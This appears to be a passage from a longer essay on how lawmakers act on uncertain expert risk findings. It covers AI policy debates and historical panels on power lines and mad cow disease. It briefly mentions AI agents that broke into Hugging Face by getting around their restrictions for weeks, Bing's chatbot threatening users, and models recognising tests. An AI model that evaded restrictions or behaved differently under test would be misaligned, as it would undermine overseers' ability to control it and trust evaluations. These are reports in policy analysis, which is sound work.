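*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy reports, found that they presented AI as unavoidable and its dangers as fixable by regulation. Industry had disproportionate weight on the committees, and the reports largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. The study mentions the precautionary principle as an alternative, under which the promoters of a technology would have to show benefits that justify its spread. That is stricter than requiring proof of safety, because a harmless but useless product would also fail.

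### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the lawmakers' problem with AI the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst where scientists understand least, which is one reason the 2026 edition of their report concentrates on emerging risks.

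Developers keep some of the missing evidence private for commercial reasons. Other evidence doesn't exist yet, and for dangers that depend on future systems, researchers have to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory.

The dilemma describes two mistakes but doesn't compare their consequences. The writers give no equivalent of the invented example's 10 percent or its price for the precaution, and choosing a standard of proof would come close to the policy advice that their rules forbid. Senators for and against a law can therefore both quote the passage.

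*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes adaptive governance, in which public institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, watch the results and revise their controls. They would neither wait for definitive proof nor impose broad restrictions based on speculative claims alone. This works for dangers that leave people time to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that superintelligence would leave no such time, so they would reject the method for the danger that worries them most. Their critics would reply that this expectation is the kind of speculative claim the method should exclude.

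### The argument over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policymakers who want "highly committal" rules should have strong evidence of the risks those rules address. They called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. They also wanted a list of possible policies and a plan matching responses to different conditions in society.

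Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of proof makes the missing evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Lawyers advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no past record of an unprecedented disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

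Casper and colleagues argue that industries have used demands for proof to buy time. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also report that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Fei-Fei Li, whom Governor Newsom asked to help lead the California review. A later note disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the affiliations. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong. Its similarity to the tobacco wording doesn't either, since people have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to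 be slight.

Industry influence is also a concern in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to American regulators. It cites earlier research on "information capture", in which companies that face regulation can gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. An agency that insists on evidence but has few staff to collect its own will depend heavily on those companies.

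The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules at once. They list fifteen such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bommasani's group also favored registration and incident reporting but, according to Casper and colleagues, gave regulators no specific role in either.

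In the invented example, suppose a reporting rule costs 0.5 and will reveal whether the product is dangerous, but a dangerous product has a 10 percent chance of causing the loss before the answer arrives. Nine times in ten the product is safe, and the only cost is the rule. If it is dangerous, the country either suffers the loss of 100 or learns in time and pays 5 for the precaution. The average cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5), or 1.95, compared with 5 for ordering the precaution immediately and 10 for waiting without finding anything out. The reporting rule stops being the cheapest choice once the chance of the loss arriving first exceeds about 42 percent.

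That result supports Casper and colleagues' view of process rules and the Bommasani group's view of committal rules, provided the reports are honest and the danger develops slowly. Neither condition is certain for AI, because developers would write most of the reports themselves, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before anyone stopped them.

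Casper and colleagues counted nine of the fifteen measures in place in the European Union in February 2025, and five more in part. The United States, Britain and Canada had one each. California has since adopted several in SB 53, partly on the advice of Bommasani's report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers agree on, likewise recommends that policymakers seek more transparency and reporting from leading developers. The remaining dispute is mostly about audits and limits on release, which cost companies more.

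### Do panels play danger down?

A legislator who compares expected losses should also ask whether a panel's estimates tend to be too low. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". They trace it to values that scientists admire, such as restraint, objectivity and skepticism, so on their account it can arise without pressure from a sponsor. Their cases include ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They also found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had underpredicted at least some key features of global warming.

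The pattern of underprediction doesn't hold for everything. *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming* (dana1981, 2012), a post on the website Skeptical Science, describes two studies that found the IPCC's projections of surface temperature accurate. Oreskes is also one of the historians who accused Nierenberg's 1983 climate committee of playing down the danger, so she already had a view on the question. A selection of famous underpredictions can't show how often panels err in either direction.

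If caution does lead panels to understate risks, the error matters most when the risk is near the threshold for acting. In the invented example, the precaution is worthwhile once the chance of harm reaches 5 percent, so a panel that reported 4 percent would put the danger just below the threshold. If the panel's caution had lowered its estimate by a quarter, the true chance would be 5.3 percent, and the legislator should act. The same error would not change the decision for a danger far from the threshold.

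### How people react to stated doubt

Panels might hide their doubts for fear of losing the public's trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments that tested this concern with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little. It fell mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words, and less when they gave a numerical range.

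Howe and colleagues (2019) gave 1,174 American adults different versions of a forecast of sea level rise. Adding the best and worst cases to the most likely figure raised the share with high trust in scientists by about 8 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the text added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. Readers apparently accept uncertainty better when it has stated limits. That is a problem for the 1985 nuclear winter report, in which the committee gave ranges but wrote that it could not estimate the most probable cooling. It is a bigger problem for the AI report, whose account of loss of control has no numbers.

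Elected politicians may react differently from newspaper readers. In work with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort and colleagues (2021) found that mayors and other officials changed their beliefs after learning research results, and valued studies with larger samples more highly. Telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay taxes made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But Vivalt and Coville, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that the officials they tested paid too little attention to the width of the margin of error and learned more readily from good news than from bad.

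Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing legislators by studying 954 Danish local politicians. The politicians misread evidence that conflicted with their opinions, and did so more when given more evidence, which supports the politics view. The researchers varied the amount of evidence and its fit with the politicians' opinions, but did not include an expert panel's doubts. None of these experiments tested how members of a national legislature respond to stated uncertainty, so applying the results to Congress is guesswork.

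### Power lines: no conclusive evidence of harm

Paul Brodeur, a writer for the *New Yorker*, warned from 1989 onward, in articles and in books such as *The Great Power-Line Cover-Up*, that the magnetic fields around power lines cause cancer. The suspicion dated from 1979, when two researchers in Colorado reported more childhood leukemia in homes near certain arrangements of electrical wires. Some community and consumer groups sued power companies to make them move, shield or bury their lines.

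Voters in Pennsylvania raised the question with their congressman, Joseph McDade, and Congress arranged for an official review. The resulting report was the National Research Council's *Possible Health Effects of Exposure to Residential Electric and Magnetic Fields* (1997), released on 31 October 1996. The review committee's sixteen members included Richard Garwin, the physicist who had handed out copies of Carson's excerpts in 1962, and Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for research on how people judge risk. Charles Stevens, the chairman, wrote that members' initial views had ranged from belief in the danger to skepticism.

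The National Research Council committee found no convincing evidence that household fields cause cancer. In the laboratory, fields affected cells only at strengths at least a thousand times higher than those in homes, and other laboratories often could not reproduce these effects. Nobody had found a way for household fields to damage DNA. It was still unclear why children in homes near the heaviest wiring were about 1.5 times as likely to develop leukemia, when researchers found no such link with the fields they measured inside homes. Older houses, traffic or air pollution might have been responsible.

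The committee was told to include a full risk assessment if the data were good enough, and it decided they were not. Some members thought any calculation was impossible, while others thought they could produce a number but that people would misunderstand it. This left legislators without the figure they needed to compare expected losses.

A rough calculation can help lawmakers weigh an uncertain verdict. David Savitz, the vice chairman, told reporters that the disease strikes about one American child in 30,000 each year (Leary 1996, *Panel Sees No Proof Of Health Hazards From Power Lines*). A risk 1.5 times as high would add one case a year for every 60,000 children near the heaviest wiring. If a million children lived in such homes, a number invented for this example, that would be about 17 extra cases a year. If there were a 10 percent chance that the wires were to blame, the expected number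 would be 1.7. Government studies put the cost of moving, shielding and burying lines at more than $1 billion a year, or about $600 million for each case prevented. By this standard it made sense to wait, but anyone who demanded proof of safety would have buried the lines.

The committee's careful wording was lost within hours. Its report stated that the evidence "has not demonstrated" a hazard, but according to the Roanoke Times (1996), Stevens told reporters that the evidence "shows" that exposure "does not constitute a threat to human health". He presented a lack of demonstrated harm as proof of safety, although he told Leary that no study can prove safety. Scott Allen reported in the Boston Globe that three members issued a separate statement warning against ruling out the fields as a hazard. A spokesman for the power company Boston Edison told Allen that the report's "third party credibility"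 should help the company find sites for new equipment.

Lawmakers mostly responded to the uncertainty by ordering research. Congress ordered studies in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, well before the verdict, and government and industry shared the $65 million cost. Virginia's legislature had the Virginia Department of Health follow the research, and the department delivered its final report to the 2001 session. Congress set no national limit on household fields. This response is the second step on the four-step scale of legislative outcomes, and it resembles what Casper and colleagues recommend, except that taxpayers paid part of the cost.

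Later reviewers kept some of the doubt in their verdicts. EMFs.info's *National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (U.S.), 1999*, a page on a website run by the British electricity industry, gives the votes of an American working group that assessed electric and magnetic fields. Nineteen members chose "possibly carcinogenic", nine thought the evidence too weak to classify, and one voted for "probably not carcinogenic". The institute's director then concluded that the fields "cannot be recognized as entirely safe". California's reviewers came closer to giving lawmakers something to calculate with, as each of the three scientists stated a degree of belief in 2002. EPRI (2009), the electricity industry's research institute, reports that two were close to the line between believing and disbelieving that the fields raise the risk of adult leukemia, and that the third was "prone to believe"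 it. British government guidance, *Electric and magnetic fields* (2013), still describes household fields as unlikely to be harmful, with some uncertainty about certain effects.

### Mad cow disease: a remote risk

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. In 1988 the government asked a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, whether the disease threatened people. In its report of February 1989, the group judged the risk remote. Its members thought cattle had probably caught BSE from sheep with scrapie, a similar illness, and people had eaten such sheep for two centuries without apparent harm. They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

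Ministers repeated the first part far more often than the second. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government told people for ten years that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had contracted a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, and that they had probably caught it from BSE. By September 2000 there were more than 80 cases.

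The judge Lord Phillips led the inquiry, which investigated for almost three years and published 16 volumes in October 2000. The Southwood report was pivotal to its work, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024). Phillips did not put all the blame on ministers. Farmers Weekly's *BSE* (2000) reports that he criticised the working party for not pointing out the possible danger from cattle that were incubating the disease but did not yet look sick. Southwood's group had advised keeping certain organs out of baby food, but if those organs were dangerous to babies, it was hard to see why adults should eat them.

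In 1989 the government went beyond the experts' advice and banned brains, spinal cords and some other cattle organs from all human food, a precaution that the doubt justified. The deflation view therefore fits the public statements better than it fits the law. But the inquiry found that officials had not explained the possible danger to the people who had to carry out the ban. The reassurance weakened the ban, because workers who believe that a rule guards against nothing have little reason to apply it strictly.

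In a Commons debate on the inquiry (Hansard, 2001), a speaker complained that the official line had left no room for any other view. According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry's lesson was that governments should take reasonable precautions even when a risk to people seems unlikely, and should be open about that risk. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left people feeling betrayed.

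### How hard anyone had looked

Both panels reassured the public while admitting doubt, but "no evidence of harm" meant much more in 1996 than in 1989. The power-line committee had more than 500 studies from 17 years of research. Southwood's group had less than a year to assess a new disease and drew on an analogy with disease in sheep. Diseases of this family incubate for years, so human cases would not have been expected by 1989 even if beef was dangerous.

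Another set of invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and researchers look for harm and find none. If their search would detect a real harm nine times in ten, the chance falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1 percent. If it would detect one only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 9 percent. If the harm would cause a loss of 100 and a precaution costs 5, the legislator should wait in the first case and act in the second, although both panels could truthfully report no evidence of harm. The leukemia finding complicates the comparison, because the power-line researchers did find something and could not explain it.

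Legislators could therefore ask panels a question that takes little work to answer: if this danger were real, would the studies done so far have detected it? For AI, Bengio and colleagues give part of the answer. They warn that models increasingly recognize tests, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence against danger than it once was.

Knowing how the two cases ended makes judgment look easier than it was at the time. An adviser who demanded proof of safety in 1989 would have banned beef, but applying that standard consistently would also have stopped many things that turned out to be harmless.

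### Testing legislators and old verdicts

The missing experiment would give legislators the same finding in different forms. Some would read that a risk is "remote", others that its probability is 2 to 10 percent, and others that experts disagree. Researchers would also tell only some legislators the legal standard of proof. If the standard changes votes more than the wording does, the argument over whether panels should admit doubt matters less than it seems. If legislators vote as their earlier opinions predict, whatever they read, the politics view is right about uncertainty.

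Old reviews could provide a second test. Historians would have to collect every verdict of a certain kind, such as all the risks that official panels called remote, including the forgotten ones, and count how many turned out to be real. If the share is usually one in a hundred, lawmakers could treat "remote" almost as a number. If it is one in ten, Brysse and colleagues are right, and precautions that looked too expensive may have been worth the money.

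Readers can also check the claim that doubt justifies delay against what governments do while they wait. A government that sincerely needs more evidence should pay for it or require companies to produce it, and should act differently once it arrives. SB 53 will allow such a check, because California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report. If legislators still ask for more evidence after several years of reported serious failures, or want stricter rules despite reassuring reports, their position probably does not depend on the evidence.
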